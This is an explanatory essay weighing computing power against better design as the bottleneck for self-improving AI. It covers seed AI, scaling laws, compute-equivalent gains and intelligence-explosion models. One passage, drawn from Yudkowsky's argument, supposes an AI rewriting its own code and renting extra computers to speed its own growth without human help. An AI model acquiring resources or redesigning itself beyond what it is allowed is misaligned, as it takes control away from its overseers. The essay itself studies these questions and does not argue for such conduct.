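# Computing power or better design: which is the bottleneck on the road to self-improving AI?

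## What "capacity" and "quality" mean, and what a seed AI is

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which better AI produces better AI research, which produces better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history it stayed speculative, because no AI could do much of an AI researcher's job. That has changed. By May 2026 the company's own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). So an old disagreement among forecasters now has practical weight. Does the road to an AI that can improve itself, and keep doing so, run mainly through more computing power, or through better algorithms and a better understanding of intelligence? (Some people answer "neither", and think the scarce thing is knowledge, data and experience.)

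Suppose a company has AI models that help its researchers but cannot yet do the research alone. It can have either a thousand times as many chips or a learning method much better than any now in use, to run on the chips it already owns. With the extra chips, it could train a far larger model using its current method, run a thousand times as many copies of its existing model, or test a thousand times as many research ideas. With the better method, it would get a smarter model for the same money. Someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck would choose the chips, partly because so many experiments would probably turn up the better method anyway. Someone who thinks design is the bottleneck would choose the method, because the current one may have a limit that a thousand times the hardware would only help the company reach sooner.

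Capacity is the amount of computation available, which covers the hardware's speed, its memory, and the number of copies of an AI it can run. Quality is how well a mind uses a given amount of computation, which covers its algorithms, organisation, judgment and ability to learn.

### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the seed

Both camps start from an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those could then design better ones again, a step Good leaves implicit. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that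 human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not choose between capacity and quality, and his paper offers support for both. He thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost, which suggests he thought more equipment would be enough. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. But he also wrote that designing the machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He added that a computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than a brain, since neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity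 presumably goes to redundancy.

Even if each machine can design a better one, an "explosion" need not follow from "even better machines". Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points better than itself on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there need not be an explosion if good ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop runs short of an input it cannot produce.

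Good's argument also starts late, with a machine already far beyond every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote about the earlier stages. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a "seed AI" as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". More strictly, a seed AI understands its own design well enough to improve it in ways that help it make further improvements.

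A seed AI can be much less intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky pictured a primitive but complete mind, with crude parts that already work together, so that the whole can use its intelligence to improve the parts. A superhuman AI isn't necessarily a seed. One can imagine a program that outclasses every living chemist and lawyer but can't improve its own code. An AI might therefore reach the seed level before or after the human level. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with something like a built-in sense for code, as people have for faces, might beat humans at programming well before it matched them in general.

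The seed is no shortcut, though. Yudkowsky insists that self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because an unintelligent program has nothing to improve itself with. An optimising compiler, which rewrites a program so that it runs faster, shows why. Run the compiler on its own code and it becomes a faster compiler, but its stock of tricks is the same as before, and a second pass finds little left to do. From there Yudkowsky sketches a gradual climb:

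- The AI improves a handful of its components, and this hardly speeds up the project.
- It takes over a significant part of the work, while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress.
- It makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who remain better at it.

Yudkowsky uses "open-ended self-improvement" for a point beyond the end of this list, where progress continues with no programmers at all. The test is whether each improvement reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next one. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate for thousands of years while human brains have stayed roughly the same, but in a seed AI the system making the improvements would also improve. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that human history is a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement, which might be very slow at first, while the AI is weak, and later faster than any exponential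 curve.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual terms for the ways a mind can exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and grows by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quality superintelligence* describes it as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent".

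Speed and numbers are both mostly matters of capacity, but they are not interchangeable. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed would.

It is harder to make up for low quality with more researchers. Suppose one in a thousand of a weak AI researcher's ideas for a better training method would work, compared with one in five of a strong researcher's. Each idea takes an experiment to test, and the company's chips can run ten experiments a week. On average, the strong researcher needs five experiments, which take half a week, and the weak one needs a thousand, which take about two years. If the company ran a thousand copies of the weak researcher at a hundred times human speed, the ideas would arrive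 almost at once, but testing them would still take about two years because the chips could run no more experiments than before. It may well take longer, since copies of one mind will tend to have the same bad ideas. And if the weak researcher could never have the right idea, no number of copies would produce it. Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing species, saying that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, while six humans have a fair advantage over one human.

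The example assumes that each test takes a lot of time or resources. When tests are quick and need few resources, such as checking whether new code gives the same answer in less time, a crowd of weak researchers can do very well by trying everything. Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three could accomplish the same things in the long run. If so, a big enough crowd would eventually succeed, and the argument is about how long that would take and what resources it would need.

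### Three uses of computing power, and a way to price an idea

AI companies spend computation, or "compute", in three ways that matter here. Training compute goes into creating a model. Inference compute goes into running it, either for customers or to assist the company's own research. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training models that never become products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. "More compute" can therefore mean a bigger model, more copies of it, or more experiments, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

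Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that allows the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. To compare it with hardware, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of the new method. If the old method needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model of a certain ability and the new one needs half as many, the compute-equivalent gain is 2, and switching methods has the same effect on training that model as doubling the hardware.

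*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a formal version in which the gain may depend on the amount of compute. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f* is the gain. A method might save no compute in a small training run and nine tenths of it in an enormous one. Such a method is called a scale-dependent algorithm. It makes it hard to credit past progress to either hardware or ideas, because the idea only helps once there is enough hardware for large training runs.

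*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition of effective compute, a closely related notion, must first fix a measure of performance, and the same is true of any gain in quality. One common choice is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). By that measure, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. They add that a fuller account would look at what models can do, and at scale.

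*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) less directly measures improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or access to tools. It looks for cases where a smaller model with the improvement beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train, the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

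Measuring quality in units of capacity is convenient but slightly misleading, because a new method may do something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. The gain then has no finite value in those units.

More capacity can improve quality, because a bigger training run can produce a cleverer model by an unchanged method. Better software can also increase capacity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the total amount of AI labour as *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute devoted to the work and *A* is the efficiency of the software. If a company runs 1,000 AI researchers and halves the computation each one needs, it can run 2,000 on the same chips, but each researcher is no more capable than before. For this reason, Forethought calls runaway growth in *A* an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen,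 because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Reaching the seed level and growing beyond it

Much of the debate about the bottleneck conflates two questions: what keeps people from building a seed AI, and what would limit a seed AI's growth once they had built it. Yudkowsky separated them in 2002, writing that nobody knew where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay or how fast progress would be after it.

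The two questions can have different answers. Perhaps a seed AI requires a conceptual advance that more chips can't produce, but once it exists, chips limit the pace because thousands of AIs doing research have to share the same machines. Or perhaps scaling up today's methods is enough to reach the seed level, and after that most progress comes from the AI's redesigns of itself. Some people suspect a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power than necessary will already exist when the missing software arrives. They expect slow progress before the threshold and very fast progress after it. So evidence that compute drove progress in the 2010s, when humans did all the research, is relevant to the first question but much less so to the second.

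The term "recursive self-improvement" has the same trouble, only worse. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the definitions that writers have used for this and neighbouring ideas since Good, and most of the terms appear once and never again. At least three senses of "recursive self-improvement" itself are now in use:

- **Any feedback.** AI helps to improve AI, however much of the work humans still do. Forethought uses the term this way, and a note from METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among others who do.
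- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** The feedback is strong enough to speed up progress with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, asks for something close to this: a closed loop in which each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, without friction eating the gains.
- **Full autonomy.** An AI designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. This is Anthropic's definition.

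Neither of the stronger senses guarantees the other. A company could replace all its human researchers with AI and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Progress could also become self-accelerating while a fixed number of humans still chose the research directions. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He could agree on every fact with someone who uses the loosest sense of recursive self-improvement and still disagree about whether it is under way.

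Whether seed AI exists in 2026 depends on which sense of the term is meant. Some kind of feedback is plainly happening. Using a calibration they call rough, Cunningham and colleagues find that it has so far been too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger. In June, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about an AI that builds its successor alone.

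## The case that computing power is the bottleneck

Most people in this camp agree that ideas are necessary, but they think good ideas come fairly easily once computers are fast enough to try them out, and help little before then. Nobody can get a faster computer by thinking harder about minds, so they conclude that hardware determines when self-improving AI will arrive.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

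Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI had achieved very little since the 1950s, despite enormous gains in computer speed, because AI researchers had mostly not had the use of the faster computers. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which Moravec rated as barely insect level. The field had begun on some of the largest machines of the day. When early results disappointed its funders, grants shrank, and laboratories bought cheaper machines for a growing number of researchers. Better technology therefore lowered the price of a 1-MIPS computer but did not lead to larger programs. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and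 computers began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

Chess is decent evidence that this is more than a coincidence of dates. IBM, Cray and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean decades, and chess programs kept improving, from very poor play in 1958 to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But this was not a clean experiment, because chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, and it suits mechanical search better than most of what people do.

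Moravec also thought that faster hardware changes which methods work. On a 1-MIPS machine, the best vision programs were hand-crafted for efficiency. On a 100-MIPS machine, a program has so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure tunes them better than a busy programmer can. Similarly, programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples. If this is right, the switch from hand-coding to learning was largely a result of better hardware.

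Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict that affordable computers suitable for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s. He expected AI research to have to wait for them, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what any person can do.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he expected $1,000 of computing to match a human brain around 2023. He added that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years.

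Kurzweil's model has its own hardware self-improvement loop. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V* because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Each quantity then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

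Those equations don't include software. Kurzweil called enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, with scanners also improving exponentially. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, Kurzweil gave 2029, the date he had always given, and said that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. On this account, hardware is the bottleneck only if the software can be counted on to be ready by the time the hardware is.

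### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). Because a research project lasts only a few years, researchers tend to treat computing power as fixed and try to improve their programs by building in what people know about, for example, chess or the human vocal tract. This works for a while and then stops working. Meanwhile, computation gets much cheaper, and a method that can use any amount of it overtakes the programs built on human knowledge. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem able to use unlimited computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

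His four main cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. More computing power mattered a great deal in all four, but so did other things.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by examining 200 million positions a second. Moravec credited forty years of progress in computer chess to "a handful of good ideas", some careful tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But Deep Blue also had a large library of openings and endgames, and its builders had consulted grandmasters to tune the way it scored a position. So Sutton's first example of search beating human knowledge also relied on a fair amount of human knowledge. Deep Blue's speed came partly from design, because its chips were wired specially for chess. By Moravec's figures, the machine had only about a three-thousandth as much computing power for other tasks.

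Go is the clearest case of a new method mattering. Sutton himself says it was important for Go programs to learn a value function by playing against themselves. A value function estimates from the board position who is winning, so the program doesn't have to search to the end of the game. Learning had played little part in Deep Blue. Programs beat the best Go players about twenty years after they beat the best chess players, and in those years programmers gained both the value function and vastly cheaper hardware, so we can't tell from Go which of the two had been the bottleneck.

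In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how sounds follow one another, beat rival methods. They used far more computation than those methods, but they were also a new idea and needed data. Moravec describes a 1992 Carnegie Mellon system that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings that thousands of volunteers supplied.

In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes, though Sutton allows that the networks still have convolution built in, meaning they look for the same features everywhere in an image. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) quotes Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on why these networks finally worked after thirty years of trying. Norvig thought computing power made the biggest difference, but he also listed a large new database of labelled pictures and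 several small improvements in training.

Sutton can accept all this. He grants that cheap computing power was no use until someone found "a means" of using it well, and his thesis is about which means work best in the long run. He wants researchers to build methods of discovery into AI systems rather than their own discoveries. Someone who thinks that design is the bottleneck could agree, and add that methods which keep improving with more computation are rare and hard to find. Sutton describes the kind of method researchers should look for, but he doesn't estimate how long it will take to find one.

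### What ten times the compute buys

In 2020 the argument acquired a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They found that pretraining loss falls as a power law in training compute:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*<sub>c</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

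Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day. *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant of about 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> that depends on how the text is split up. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for the available compute. Enlarging the model without adding data, or the reverse, soon brings diminishing returns.

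For a model trained with 1 petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66. This means that predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 14 equally likely tokens. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.37, equivalent to a choice between about 11. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same 11%, because 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or roughly a million times.

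The trend impressed people because it was reliable, even though the gains looked small for the computing power required. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending, so a company could estimate what a giant training run would achieve before paying for it. Design details also seemed to matter very little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrow ones. But both were Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so the comparison doesn't show how a different type of network would perform.

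Researchers have since revised the formula. They usually add a floor, *L*<sub>∞</sub>, because nobody could predict every word of a text however much computing they had:

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Only the excess over the floor now shrinks as a power law, at a rate set by α, while *A* sets the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments, whose slopes can differ between regimes. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data also turned out to be wrong, and developers switched to the "Chinchilla" recipe in 2022, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts. A scaling law gives the return on compute for one training method, so a better method, such as the Chinchilla recipe, has a better curve.

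### From lower loss to intelligence

A lower loss means only that a model predicts text better. The scaling hypothesis links better prediction to intelligence. Branwen wrote about it in response to GPT-3, which OpenAI had made 117 times larger than GPT-2 with very little change to the design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had built in that ability. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once people have found a type of network that scales, they can simply train larger ones on varied data, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps the network predict.

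Branwen argues for this from what a model has to learn at each stage. At first it can cut its loss quickly by learning which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. Later gains are smaller and harder to get. Always knowing whether "he" or "she" should come next, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference at once. Keeping track of who in a story is dead lowers the loss even less. So the last small reductions in loss may require most of what we call reasoning, and an 11% cut might make a model much more capable.

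More computing power might also achieve very little. Branwen says the argument seemed unconvincing for years, since a model might need more text than exists, or use its extra capacity to memorise trivia. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, but even then nobody could say which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and Branwen knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities.

Branwen attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this version, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and they need large computers to find them. More compute therefore makes the researchers more productive, rather than making the models smarter as it does under the strong version. A shortage of chips would slow progress under either version, but a company could reach human-level AI just by buying more chips only if the strong version is true.

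### Something worth scaling

The obvious objection is that more computing power helps only if there is a suitable design to scale up. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray, whom Branwen quotes, noted that by an optimistic estimate of the brain's power, supercomputers should have been approaching human intelligence. They weren't, and Gray concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental". Running a 1999 database on a million times more hardware would only have made it faster.

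Branwen replies that Gray was right about the software of 1999 but wrong about the mystery. Neural networks already existed, but making them work required years of trial and error on large machines, which no supercomputer's owner would have allowed. In Branwen's words, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that researchers in the 1990s had some pretty good ideas but could only demonstrate them on a scale too small to convince anyone.

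OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 shows how the trial and error works. OpenAI kept changing the program's design and training setup as the program learned. It then trained a new copy from scratch with the final design. The copy needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. Starting with the final design would have been better, but OpenAI had worked out that design by doing the larger run first.

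Some experimental evidence also supports this case. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests of several well-known improvements on a small language model of 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale had a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 in large models and little or none in small ones. Researchers with only small computers might therefore test the most valuable ideas and discard them. The evidence is thin because Josephson's team tested only one small model size and took the figures for larger models from published work.

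Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he reckons equal about two of today's. Patel answered that the Transformer caught on because people kept confirming its value at ever larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a related objection to Josephson. He says that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. That seems fair, but it concedes that finding a method takes only enough compute to see that it works, which can be far less than the most anyone has.

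So the reply explains why the ideas could not have succeeded much before the hardware existed, but it doesn't show that ideas promptly follow hardware. By Branwen's own account, the world had enough computing power to train GPT-3 decades earlier, if anyone had been willing to use it that way. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Branwen therefore wrote in 2020 that there was a hardware overhang and that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human", meaning that most laboratories lacked the conviction to spend the money. That is a surprising claim in the best-known defence of scaling, and it is consistent with the hardware-first view only if "computing power" means the computing that people with the right idea can get.

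### What had come true by 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil got the timing about right. Moravec expected progress to speed up sharply after 1998, and it did. He also predicted that manufacturers would train programs on big central computers, with perhaps a thousand times the power of a customer's robot, and then copy the results into every robot. Kurzweil expected computers to read on their own, and build models of what they read, by the second decade of the century, and GPT-3 came out in 2020. He favored brain scans as the source of the software, but language models did not come from them. This is roughly what we would expect if hardware determines when progress happens and researchers find one method or another to use it. Still, these are only two forecasters, and the leading models did not come from the thousand-dollar computers they had in mind, since training GPT-3 alone cost about $5 million.

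The scaling camp's predictions did better still. In 2020 Branwen wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, and able to plan and write code. A note added in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." The sceptical essay *Larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning, but it was wrong about what GPT-3's successors could do. By February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that models had progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work. In the same interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever techniques matter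 very little.

But raw compute is only one of the seven ingredients in Amodei's hypothesis. Others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and a training objective that can keep scaling. The objective is a matter of design, and a new one seems to have made a large difference recently. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Amodei says that reinforcement learning scales just as pretraining did, so the speedup could be credited to scaling or to a new method, and I doubt the label matters much. Sutton, by contrast, thinks language models are a dead end because they can't learn on the job and no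 amount of scaling will fix that, as Patel reports in *Richard Sutton* (2025).

Even if compute drove most of this progress, that would not show that compute limits the self-improvement loop. Suppose that over some period an AI company's chips became a thousand times more powerful in total, its methods a thousand times more efficient, and its research staff ten times larger. Its models would be far better, but nobody could tell from the record which input had been scarce, because all three increased. The loop would also change the balance of inputs, since AIs doing research could make ideas plentiful while the supply of chips stayed much the same.

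The bitter lesson is an especially poor guide to what would happen if a company's AIs spent six months redesigning themselves on the chips it already owns, because Sutton's general methods win by using computation that keeps getting cheaper. He remarks in passing that if computation were constant, using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". The company would be close to that case, except that much of the knowledge would be the AIs' own. Someone who thinks compute would limit this self-improvement needs a different argument, such as that the AIs would have ideas much faster than the chips could test them. That may well be true, but it depends on how much computing it takes to test an idea, which a scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't measure.

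## The case that better design is the bottleneck

Those who think design is the bottleneck argue that people have, or will soon have, more computing power than a well-designed mind would need, but don't know how to use it. They can agree that AI needs fast computers, but a company can't get the missing knowledge just by buying more chips.

Yudkowsky has made the fullest version of this case. He began it in the 2002 paper that introduced seed AI and developed it in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A long technical report followed in 2013.

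### How a bad design wastes hardware

In 2002 Yudkowsky argued that intelligence has no single essence. He described a mind as a "supersystem" of parts that do different jobs and depend on one another, like the organs of a body. An animal without a heart can't hunt at all, because its other organs stop working too. Similarly, a program that can search through possibilities but can't form concepts lacks most of what it needs, and a faster computer won't supply what is missing. Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain much of physics. Enthusiasts had boasted that early neural networks shared the brain's parallel architecture, but he replied that they shared, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

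Chess shows how much hardware a poor method can waste. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs about 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only two moves further. Kasparov examined a tiny fraction of the positions Deep Blue did and still won a game of their 1997 match, because he knew which lines were worth considering. Some programs might gain nothing from more hardware. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, an enormous hand-built database of common-sense facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

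Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is also far from the best use of its hardware, because evolution is a limited designer. It can't make two changes that help together but do harm separately. For example, the genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't easily give one of the spare words a new meaning, since that would garble proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A human engineer could plan all the changes and make them together. Yudkowsky also points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having about a hundred trillion synapses. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of intelligence lay exactly at the level of the first species able to ask about them.

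That seems right, but better designs can exist and still be extremely hard for both people and AI to find.

Yudkowsky does think that hardware matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares a better algorithm to a $1 million innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1% better. A company worth $10 million would be foolish to buy it, but a company worth $1 billion should buy it at once. Similarly, an AI with more hardware gains more from each improvement in design, and on a very weak computer the design may not be worth improving. Yudkowsky even allows that someone might start an intelligence explosion by running an existing AI on vastly more hardware. But because each new algorithm changes what a given computer can do, he thinks that there is no fixed amount of computing power at which AI becomes possible, and that it is pointless to forecast AI from the falling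 price of chips.

### Reinvesting intelligence

An AI that can do some of the design work changes the rate of progress. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the interest every year, he collects $15,000 over 30 years. If he reinvests it at the same rate, he gains about $33,000, and his yearly income more than quadruples.

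Yudkowsky calls the growth of human culture weak self-improvement, because human brains stay the same. A seed AI would be capable of strong self-improvement, in which discoveries also improve the mind that makes them.

Reinvestment does not necessarily lead to an explosion. Yudkowsky explains when it would by using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. For an AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. A series of machines whose gains fall from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 has a *k* of 0.5.

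The delay between one step and the next also matters. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction, had a *k* of 1.0006 in 1942, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow enough for Fermi to control because the pile depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. If the pile had reached the same *k* without them, its neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

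Yudkowsky argues that an AI can reinvest its intelligence faster by rewriting code than by building chip factories. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour, with the proceeds reinvested, returns about 6,300 times its value in a year, far more than one that returns a hundred times its value in that time. So he expects an AI to start by improving its own code, and perhaps renting extra computers, long before it needs anyone to build better chips. This is the main reason he thinks self-improvement could be very fast on existing hardware.

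A pessimist can answer that the returns on thinking may be too small. Suppose an AI's improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. Then 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the total improvement only to 3.001, so the process has practically stopped. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". He doubts it mainly because evolution seems to have made human ancestors steadily cleverer without needing ever more time for each gain.

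He therefore expects "bottleneck or breakthrough": most AIs will get stuck without human help, a few will improve explosively, and very few will spend long in between.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the same idea in an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, counting skilled effort for more than unskilled effort. It can come from the AI's developers, from the rest of the world, or from the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, meaning how much effort it takes to raise its intelligence by one unit.

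Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 on some scale, and a human team supplies one unit of optimisation power a year. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the AI gains one point every year. If the AI then takes over all the research, with optimisation power equal to its own intelligence, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*. The AI's intelligence now grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months.

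But perhaps the easy improvements come first, and recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, so that *R* = *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*I* = 1, and the AI still gains only one point a year, as it did with the human team. When its intelligence reaches 8, it does eight times as much research, but each point is eight times as hard to gain.

| Who does the research | Recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
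|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team of fixed size | Constant | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| AI | Constant | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| AI | Rises in proportion to intelligence | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| AI | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

In the last row, the AI's intelligence would become infinite after a year, so the equation must stop applying before then. Bostrom cited the history of computer chips as a reason to think something like that row was possible. If a roughly constant amount of design effort doubled chips' power every 18 months, then the same effort kept producing bigger gains, and recalcitrance must have been falling.

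The chip industry kept putting more into research, so its record is much weaker evidence that improvement gets easier than it would be if effort had stayed constant. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes a similar point about other industries, citing Nagy and colleagues' finding that production doubled in less time than it took costs to halve. Falling costs may then reflect growing effort. The same essay suggests that recalcitrance could rise because a more intelligent system may have to be more complex. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) concludes that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that their evidence doesn't support.

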